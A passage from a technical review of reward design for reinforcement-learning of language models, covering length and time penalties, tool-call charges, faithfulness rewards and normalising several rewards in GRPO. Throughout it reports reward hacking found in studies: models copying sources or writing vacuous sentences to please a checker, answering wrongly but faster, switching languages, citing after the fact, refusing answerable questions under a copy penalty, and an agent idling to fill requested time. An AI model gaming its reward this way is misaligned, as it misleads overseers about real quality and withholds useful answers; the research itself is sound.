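The tight budget lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on the harder test but did not lower it on the routine one. A developer who measured accuracy only on the routine test would have chosen 512 tokens. The losses are mostly on problems that need long calculations. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on problems that had taken fewer than 512 tokens before training and fell by 5.9 points on problems that had taken at least 2,048 without hitting the cut-off.

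A length penalty can also raise accuracy when a model has trouble stopping. Before reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter model finished only 45.9% of its traces on the routine test, often because it repeated itself. A budget of 3,072 raised this to 93.9%, and pair accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues replaced the reward for better probabilities with random noise, and nearly all traces still finished. The length penalty alone was enough to teach stopping, but the probabilities became more accurate only with the reward for improving them.

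None of these models collapsed, even with a budget of 512. Zhuang and colleagues do not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a small penalty stays small when everything else in the group is equal. This may have helped prevent collapse, but they did not compare training with and without the division.

### When tokens and seconds disagree

Users wait for seconds, and a model that calls tools can spend most of them waiting. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time over $N$ steps as

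$$t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i + w_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the time that step $i$ spends generating text and $w_i$ is the time it spends waiting for tools. A token penalty affects only $g_i$.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. One answer has 600 tokens and makes four searches of 5 seconds each, so it takes 26 seconds. Another has 1,800 tokens and makes no searches, so it takes 18 seconds. A token penalty favours the first answer, although the user waits 8 seconds longer for it. On hardware that generates tokens half as fast, the first answer takes 32 seconds and the second takes 36, so the penalty favours the faster answer.

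Tool delays can also change which model is best. Ma and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen3 on text adventure games, giving each the same amount of time. In one game with no tool delay and a time budget of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models because it could take more turns. When each action took about 50 seconds, all sizes took a similar number of turns and the largest model did best in every game.

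### Training and testing agents against the clock

Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work within a deadline $T$ given in the prompt. It can call a timer to see how much time has passed. Their reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t > T \\ r_f & \text{if on time but wrong} \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\left(\dfrac{\pi t}{2T}\right) & \text{if on time and right} \end{cases}$$

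where $r_f$ is a fixed payment for correct format and punctuality. The last term grows as the model uses more of its time. A right answer after a third of the allowance gets half of this bonus, and one at the deadline gets all of it. The method therefore rewards careful use of the time available, and a developer who wants the fastest right answer would have to reverse the last term.

The table shows the share of answers that finished on time when the deadline was three quarters of the time the model normally took.

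| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Supervised examples with a timer | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| The same, then ordinary GRPO | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| The same, then the timed reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the supervised examples. The timed reward added two more problems out of 30 on AIME and nothing on MATH. But ordinary GRPO reversed much of the gain from the examples, so a developer who continues training for correctness probably needs some reward for finishing on time to preserve it. Ma and colleagues report that on-time answers on AIME rose by 23 points from the original model to the final one, while accuracy rose by less than 7.

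More recent agents differ widely in how closely they keep to a requested working time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, compared with 4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable about twice as long. Each model ran in its own company's coding software, but changing the software affected the results much less than changing the model.

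Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts could be classified, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. They did not trace this behaviour to a particular kind of training. Still, a reward that grows with elapsed time, like the one in *Timely Machine*, would be as high for sleeping as for working, unless the extra time had to improve the answer.

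### Charging for tool calls

The simplest way to discourage slow tool use is to subtract a fixed amount for each call:

$$R = r - \mu m$$

where $m$ is the number of calls and $\mu$ is the price of one. A count is free of timing noise and easy to explain. But Ma and colleagues object to budgets based on the number of calls because they ignore how long each tool takes. A calculator that answers in 0.1 seconds would cost as much as a program that runs for a minute. Three searches sent at once would cost three times as much as one, even if the user waited no longer.

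A developer can set a separate penalty for each tool, based on its typical delay. At 0.01 points per second, the penalty is 0.05 for a 5-second search and 0.001 for the calculator. This removes the worst distortion, but the penalty can still teach a model to answer from memory when it should look something up. The problem is the same as with length, because when every answer in the group is wrong, the one with the fewest searches gets the highest reward. Applying the penalty only to correct answers avoids this, though a lucky guess would still get a higher reward than a correct answer found by searching.

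*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* scores each turn on whether the tool call was accurate and how much useful information it added. The training penalises repeated mistakes but not useful calls. The error rate for single actions fell by about 20% during training, and the overall score on a validation set rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. Scoring a turn requires judging what the call contributed, which takes more compute than a count.

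### Rewarding parallel generation

A model can generate text faster without making it shorter. A diffusion language model starts with a block of masked positions and fills in several at each pass through the network, while an ordinary model writes one token per pass. Filling in more positions at once is faster but causes more mistakes. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model with GRPO on two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the average number of tokens per pass.

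The speed reward tended to dominate. When every answer in a group was wrong, the answers differed only in speed, so the model could improve its score by giving wrong answers faster. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness with length. Hu and colleagues drop groups that have no correct answer and groups in which all answers have nearly the same speed. They also normalise the two rewards separately and add a loss term that makes the tokens of correct answers more likely. The total reward on school mathematics problems eventually collapsed without the filter, and the accuracy reward drifted down without the extra loss term.

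The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7.32 tokens per pass on four mathematics and coding benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it reached 11.10, compared with 2.50 and 2.70 for two earlier reinforcement learning methods.

The number of tokens per pass does not depend on how busy the machine is, so it is a steadier training signal than time in seconds. However, rewarding it can encourage padding. An answer of 1,000 tokens at 10 per pass takes 100 passes, the same as an answer of 300 tokens at 3 per pass, but the longer answer gets a higher reward. Rewarding a low number of passes would remove that incentive, though it could make answers too short.

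### Noisy clocks and changing hardware

Measured time depends on the server's load, the network and the other answers in the batch, as well as on what the model did. In the four-answer example, the faithful answer A failed the speed check and tied with B, the quick answer that made something up. If A missed the limit only because a search server was slow, a rerun might give it a total of 3. A's advantage would then rise from +1 to +1.51 and B's would fall from +1 to +0.30, even though neither answer's text had changed.

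Under GRPO, a reward that varies continuously with time can also amplify timing noise. If eight correct answers all take about 10 seconds, with random differences of a tenth of a second, dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. The errors cancel on average, but the updates become noisier. A developer can reduce the noise by rounding times, ignoring differences below a threshold, or subtracting the mean without dividing.

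Calculating a time is often better than measuring it during training. The trainer can multiply the token count by a typical generation speed and add a standard delay for each tool. Ma and colleagues did part of this by assigning artificial delays to actions in their games. They also multiplied the measured generation time by a factor that imitated faster or slower devices, which encouraged the model to check the timer instead of assuming a fixed speed. However, they evaluated the Qwen3 models on one type of machine with eight GPUs, so the evaluation does not test how well this behaviour transfers to other hardware.

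Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured real time with a clock outside the agent's container, so the agent could check the time but not alter the recorded duration. The same separation is useful in training, where changing the clock could otherwise become the easiest way to earn a reward for speed.

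## Faithfulness to sources as a reward term, from 2025

A program can time an answer or parse its JSON without understanding the text, but checking whether a passage supports a sentence requires comparing their meanings. The faithfulness score therefore usually comes from another language model, which makes mistakes. Even an accurate score can teach the model being trained to copy the passages, because copying is the easiest way to raise the score.

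### Support, truth and the model's own reasoning

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) defines a reasoning step as faithful to its context if the supplied documents state or logically imply every claim in it. A faithful step can still be false. Suppose a company's handbook allows 30 days for refunds, but the company has since extended the period to 60. A model that answers 30 days from the handbook is faithful but wrong. If it instead recalls the correct figure from its training data, the answer is unfaithful because the handbook doesn't support it. A developer who wants true answers therefore needs accurate documents as well as a faithful model.

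Faithfulness to sources is also different from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can recall an answer from memory and then write a justification that the documents fully support. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried to train for faithful reasoning by rewarding models whose decisions depended on their written reasoning, but the reward made no measurable difference. One explanation is that a model can come to depend on the presence of some reasoning text but not on its content. In the rest of this section, "faithful" means that the documents support what the model writes.

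### From sentences to a score

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, describe the usual reward for long answers. A checker reads the passages $P$ and one sentence $y_s$, and returns the probability $g(y_s, P)$ that the passages support the sentence. The reward is the share of the answer's $n$ sentences for which this probability reaches a threshold $\kappa$, here 0.5:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[g(y_s, P) \geq \kappa\right]$$

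If three sentences get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the answer scores 2/3. Deleting the last sentence raises the score to 1. Deleting the second as well leaves it at 1, so the reward does not depend on how much information the answer contains.

The checker in their experiments, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 against human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would give 0.5. The checker also has to run separately on each sentence, which adds to the scoring compute described earlier.

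*GTA-RAG* (2026) rewards retrieval, so it doesn't need a sentence checker. Each training question comes with a list of the documents needed to answer it. A search adds 0.25 to the reward for each needed document it finds for the first time and subtracts 0.1 if it finds none. A correct final answer adds 2 if the model has retrieved every needed document and 1 otherwise, while a wrong answer subtracts 1. These rewards can be computed with little error, but only if the right documents are known in advance. The model could also retrieve all of them and then answer from memory.

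### Training for correct answers alone

A correct answer can hide unfaithful reasoning. In the *GRACE* test set, 49.5% of reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. (The test set consists of traces on which automatic judges disagreed, so the rate for ordinary traces may differ.)

Pham, Le and Luu trained three sizes of Qwen3 using GRPO, once with a reward for the answer alone and once with an added reward for faithful steps. The table gives answer scores on logic questions and on questions that require facts from several passages, and the average faithfulness of the steps, as rated by two judges.

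| Model | Reward | Logic | Several passages | Faithful, Qwen judge | Faithful, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | answer | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | untrained | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | answer | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
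| 8B | untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | answer | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Training on answers alone made the smallest model more accurate but less faithful. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off to a lesser degree, and the 4-billion-parameter model did not show it. Adding the reward for steps improved accuracy and faithfulness at every size, although faithfulness rose by a point or less on the 4-billion-parameter model.

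The faithfulness figures are not fully independent of the training signal. The step reward came from a model trained on labels that at least two of three language models agreed on. One of the three also served as the Qwen judge, and another came from the same family as the Gemma judge. The higher answer scores do not have this problem.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, also found that accuracy and faithfulness can rise together. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores for format, citations, the answer and faithfulness. For the faithfulness score, a judge checks whether the reasoning follows the model's plan, stays within its declared sources, supports the answer and agrees with the cited text. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents, a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score rose from 35.8% to 53.1%, and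 the share of its traces judged faithful rose from 58.5% to 83.9%. Since the comparison is with the untrained model, part of both gains may come from rewarding correct answers. A 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed near zero on both measures.

### When to introduce the reward

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. They checked whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the next piece of reasoning uses the retrieved text, and whether the answer follows from the final reasoning. Search-R1, an agent trained only for correct answers, scored lowest on using the retrieved text. A judge accepted 68.5% of its post-search reasoning on simple questions and 56.4% on questions that require several facts.

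Search-R1 was much less faithful when trained with an added format reward. On the simple questions, only 24.1% of its reasoning was accepted, while the share of correct answers was almost unchanged. The agent's output had the required tags, but the reasoning inside them did not use the documents, and the agent often went straight to its next query without discussing what it had found.

The VERITAS method adds a reward for using the retrieved text, with a weight of 0.05 against 1 for a correct answer. It uses PPO, which does not divide rewards by their spread within each group, so the added reward keeps its small weight. Zhou and colleagues compared two training schedules. One applied the new reward throughout training, while the other rewarded only correct answers during the first pass through the data and then gradually raised the new reward's weight. The table shows averages over seven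 sets of questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning that uses the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Faithfulness reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Faithfulness reward delayed | 44.7% | 69.7% |

The paper says that starting early lowers accuracy because it reduces exploration, but accuracy with the early start was no lower than with the original reward. Compared with starting early, the delay raised accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered faithfulness by 6.9 points, so some developers would prefer the earlier start. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the faithfulness scores, so the scores may overstate the improvement.

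### Withholding credit for unsupported claims

In a weighted sum of rewards, a correct answer can make up for invented evidence. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) used a gate to prevent this in a medical agent with 7 billion parameters. Rewarding only correct answers raised the agent's average accuracy on four medical tests from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims without a supporting citation from 16.5% to 31.8%. The agent was answering from memory and adding citations afterwards.

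Their reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

The accuracy score $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return relevant text. For faithfulness, a checker estimates how strongly the cited text supports each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score; otherwise it is −0.5. Because each claim must pass the threshold, well-supported claims cannot offset an invented one.

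The last term, $r_{\text{concise}}$, falls from 0 to −1 as the number of searches rises from zero to eight. Chen and colleagues added it because an agent could otherwise collect many documents and cite several for each claim to raise the chance that one of them satisfies the checker.

Suppose an agent answers correctly after two relevant searches, and its four claims each score 0.9. It earns 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.025 = 1.625. If one claim drops to 0.6, the total falls to −0.075. A wrong answer with four well-supported claims would earn 0.625, so under this reward, a faithful wrong answer scores higher than a correct answer with one unsupported claim.

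Such a gate also breaks the tie in the four-answer example. If structure and speed count only when an answer is faithful, the totals for A, B, C and D become 2, 0, 1 and 0. The advantages are then +1.51, −0.90, +0.30 and −0.90. The faithful answer A now ranks well above the quick answer B, but training slightly encourages C, whose structure is broken.

The table shows what each part of the medical reward contributed.

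| Reward | Accuracy | Claims without valid support |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Without the charge for searches | 74.9% | 5.8% |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Without the gate or the faithfulness term | 74.8% | 28.5% |

The additive faithfulness term by itself cut the share of unsupported claims from 28.5% to 12.8%, and adding the gate cut it to 4.7%. Chen and colleagues did not test the gate without the additive term. The penalty for searches made little difference. GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, judged the claims. Physicians who checked a sample found a similar gap between the full model and the one trained on answers alone.

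Requiring every claim to pass favours answers with few claims. If each claim passes independently with probability 0.95, four claims all pass 81% of the time and ten all pass 60% of the time. Even so, the model covered more of the evidence that physicians considered important, scoring 82.6 compared with 58.7 with the reward for answers alone. But doubling the weight on faithfulness to 1 led to hedging, and accuracy fell by about a point.

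Chen and colleagues also replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the full model but by 5.2 for the model trained on answers alone, which suggests that the full model was using the evidence. This dependence is a disadvantage when search fails. With no documents, the full model answered 54.6% of questions correctly and the other model 67.8%.

### Why the score rises with copying

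These studies combined faithfulness with a check on the final answer. In its main experiments, *Copying Is Not Grounding* instead used only the share of supported sentences as the reward, and the answers were longer explanations. The paper counts a sentence as copied if at least half its words are in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts. The reward is the weighted average of the two:

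$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

When the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, copying more raises the reward even if the authored sentences become no more reliable. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, $s_c$ was 0.958 and $s_a$ was 0.847. An answer would therefore score 0.847 on average with no sentences copied, 0.90 with half of them copied, and 0.958 with all of them copied.

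This difference in the checker's scores is real. Human annotators found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones in another dataset. Even a perfect checker would therefore favour copying, whereas the policies in Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimisation exploited errors in a reward model. The reward measures support correctly, but it does not measure whether the model explains things in its own words, which the developer also wants.

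### How penalties moved the problem

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. In the table, exact match is the share of known short answers that appear in the response. A vacuous sentence is one the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
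|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO raised the reward almost to its maximum but made the answers much less useful. By the end, 81% of them contained no authored sentence. Llama-3.1-8B exploited the reward differently, by writing sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward reached 99.8 while exact match fell to 0.5%.

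The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. The formula for the best policy under this penalty suggests why the penalty could not solve the problem. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 used here, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer about 12 times as likely relative to the reference model, whether or not the answer is actually better. A larger $\beta$ would weaken this pressure, but also the incentive for real improvements. Pham and colleagues relied on this argument and did not test a larger value.

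The copy penalty subtracted 0.071 times the share of copied words from the reward, where 0.071 was the measured difference between $s_c$ and $s_a$ on the training questions. This removed the average advantage of copying, and the model shifted to refusals, which contain almost no copied words. Across all models and datasets, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

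DPO on pairs ranked by the share of supported sentences also increased copying. The share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 44.9% even when the two answers in each pair contained about the same amount of copying.

### Scoring sentences instead of answers

GRPO makes the problem harder to correct because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose answer 1 has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and answer 2 has two supported sentences that the model wrote itself and one unsupported sentence. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then encourages the copied sentence in answer 1 and discourages the two supported sentences in answer 2.

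This happens often in real samples. Of the sentences that GRPO's advantage affected, it encouraged 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the authored ones that were supported and not vacuous.

Authored-Sentence Credit, or ASC, scores each sentence separately:

$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[c(y_s) < 0.5]\;\mathbf{1}[g(y_s, q) < \kappa]\;\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln g(y_s, P)}{\ln \kappa}\right)$$

Here $c(y_s)$ is the share of copied words and $q$ is the question. A sentence gets zero credit if it is copied or if the question alone supports it. Otherwise, its credit rises with the checker's confidence. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the credit is 0.26 at a probability of 0.6, 0.58 at 0.75 and 0.85 at 0.9.

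ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group, across answers:

$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sentence credits and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Every token in the sentence gets this advantage, and the rest of GRPO stays the same. If the checker is certain about the good sentences in the example, the credits are 0, 1 and 1 for answer 1 and 1, 1 and 0 for answer 2. The four good sentences each get +0.71, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one each get −1.41.

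A sentence that fails any test has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence earns credit. However, ASC ignores how a sentence affects later ones, so a short quotation that introduces two good explanations still gets a negative advantage.

### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets and tested them on those two and three others, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma-4-31B, a judge not used in training, measured the error rate, the share of authored sentences without support. A second checker, also not used in training, counted the supported authored sentences. The sentence reward scores each sentence for support but doesn't test for copying or vacuity, and is close to the approach of Wu and colleagues.

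| Training | Error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 0.2% |

The copy penalty gave the lowest error rate because the model rarely answered. Across the 20 combinations, ASC cut the error rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. With ASC, the model never copied more, refused more or wrote more vacuous sentences than the original model.

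Both the tests and the sentence-level comparison mattered. The sentence reward still increased copying, and removing only the copy test from ASC raised copying above its original level. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on one unfamiliar dataset rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Going back to one advantage per answer raised the error rate on four of the five datasets.

Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences after ASC, but the reduction was smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions, they judged 33.2% of sentences unsupported before ASC and 24.8% after. This is a relative reduction of about 25%, compared with 38% based on the automatic judge's figures for the same model and dataset.

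ASC's lead also depends on how much copying or refusing a developer will accept. Pham and colleagues ruled out a method on a dataset if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 points, or if answers became more than 15% shorter. Under this rule, ASC had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. When they allowed increases of up to 10 points, it was lowest in only 8. On Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, training with the sentence reward gave an average error rate of 4.5%, compared with 5.4% for ASC, but increased copying by about 3 points over the original model.

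The answers did not become clearly better overall. Two language models that compared whole answers rated ASC about equal to the original model, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Human annotators preferred ASC in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied.

### Limits of sentence credit

ASC relies on its checker to assess both support and vacuity. Training therefore encourages false inferences that the checker accepts and discourages valid ones that it rejects. Testing with other judges can reveal these errors but does not remove them from the training signal.

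The copy test compares only exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. Even so, near-copies were less common in the trained model than in the original in 17 of the 20 combinations. Longer training could make them more common, because the checker accepts authored sentences more often when they stay close to the passages.

A more immediate problem is that ASC gives no credit for declining to answer, and the trained models answered most of the questions that the original model had rightly refused. In those cases the judge usually preferred the refusal, and ASC's win rate was only 32%. A developer would need a separate reward for refusing when the passages lack the answer. Where readers want exact quotations, as they might in legal work, the ordinary faithfulness reward may be better.

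Pham and colleagues trained for faithfulness alone and did not test combining it with a reward for speed or brevity. Such a reward would strengthen the incentive to drop sentences that the ordinary reward already creates, and it would work against ASC, whose answers were longer than the original model's. Because speed is a property of the whole answer, a developer would also have to add an answer-level advantage to the sentence-level one and choose their relative scale.

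## Normalising several rewards in GRPO, from 2025

Choosing the relative scale of two rewards is hard even when both apply to the whole answer. GRPO adds the rewards first and then divides by the spread of the total, so they often don't matter equally, though developers who add two rewards usually expect them to. Since September 2025, several research groups have proposed normalising the rewards separately, by centring and scaling each one within the group of answers before adding them. This fixes some faults and creates others. In the four-answer example, the answer that makes something up ranks first.

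### The reward with the largest spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measured a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. In a very large group, the correlation for reward $i$ is

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training follows the second almost alone.

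MO-GRPO normalises each reward before adding:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

Each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two.

The change can alter which answer ranks first. Suppose three answers score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one reward and 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05 on another. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.26, +0.07 and +1.19, so the third answer wins. MO-GRPO gives −0.30, +0.46 and −0.16, so the middle answer wins. (The rewards come from *MO-GRPO*, but the GRPO advantages printed there do not follow from its formula.)

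Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured accuracy, and the other reward, which varied more, measured readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it answered in English instead of Japanese. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the original.

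| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO and 14.7% before training. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, which reduced the GRPO model's share to 1.2%. The judge preferred this model's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Normalisation therefore protected against a badly designed reward, but fixing the reward worked nearly as well.

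Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can leave both scores almost unchanged. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. Training Qwen2.5-3B with MO-GRPO moved the first score from 5.55 to 5.51 and the second from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but it means that training brought almost no improvement.

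Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change its normalised value. This is convenient for learned reward models, whose scales are arbitrary. It also means a weight applied before normalisation has no effect.

### GDPO and the two-answer example

Liu and colleagues, at Nvidia, arrived at the same normalisation in January 2026 and applied the weights afterwards. For answer $j$ to prompt $i$, GDPO computes

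$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \text{mean}(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,G)})}{\text{std}(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,G)})}, \qquad A^{(i,j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)}$$

and then normalises the sums over the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat{A}^{(i,j)} = \frac{A^{(i,j)} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Some runs failed to converge without it. This step also means that only the ratios between the weights matter.

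Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned that GRPO gives different combinations of rewards the same advantage. Their example has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and uses the standard deviation that divides by $G-1$. The table leaves out GDPO's batch step, and its last row adds a case that neither method separates.

| Checks passed by the first answer | Checks passed by the second answer | GRPO | GDPO |
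|---|---|---|---|
| none | one | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| none | both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| one | both | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| only the first | only the second | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When the other answer passes neither check, GRPO gives an answer the same credit for passing both checks as for passing one, whereas GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both. In the last row, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. With equal weights, they also cancel in a three-answer case that Liu and colleagues present as a success for GDPO. The scores there are (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and all three advantages are zero.

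The problem also affects continuous rewards. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained image-captioning models on continuous scores for correctness, coverage and language. They proved that, when the other answers in the group are fixed, GRPO's advantage for an answer depends only on the total of its scores. Normalising each score separately removes this restriction, and they report that it produced better captions than GRPO.

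### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools. They gave 1 point for correct format and between −3 and 3 points for the accuracy of the calls. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
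| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The gains over GRPO were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format.

Dropping the standard deviation is a simpler change, and in the two-answer example it gives advantages of ±0.5 for passing one check and ±1 for passing both. In this experiment, however, the model trained this way never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. The scales of the rewards may also have mattered, since accuracy covered six points and format only one. When all the answers in a group make equally good calls, only format separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies that small difference. The model may have needed this amplification to learn the format, even though the same effect makes a small length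 weight dangerous.

In mathematics, an answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. For AIME 2024, the table gives accuracy first, then the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

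Both methods lost accuracy on this test, but GDPO lost less than GRPO. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO gave fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so the accuracy results are less consistent than Liu and colleagues suggest in their summary. On the smallest model, GRPO's reward for correctness began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

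For programming, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed and gave a point for brevity only if the program passed every test. In a second pair of runs they added a point for code that ran without errors. The averages below cover four sets of problems.

| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Over length limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
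| Two | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
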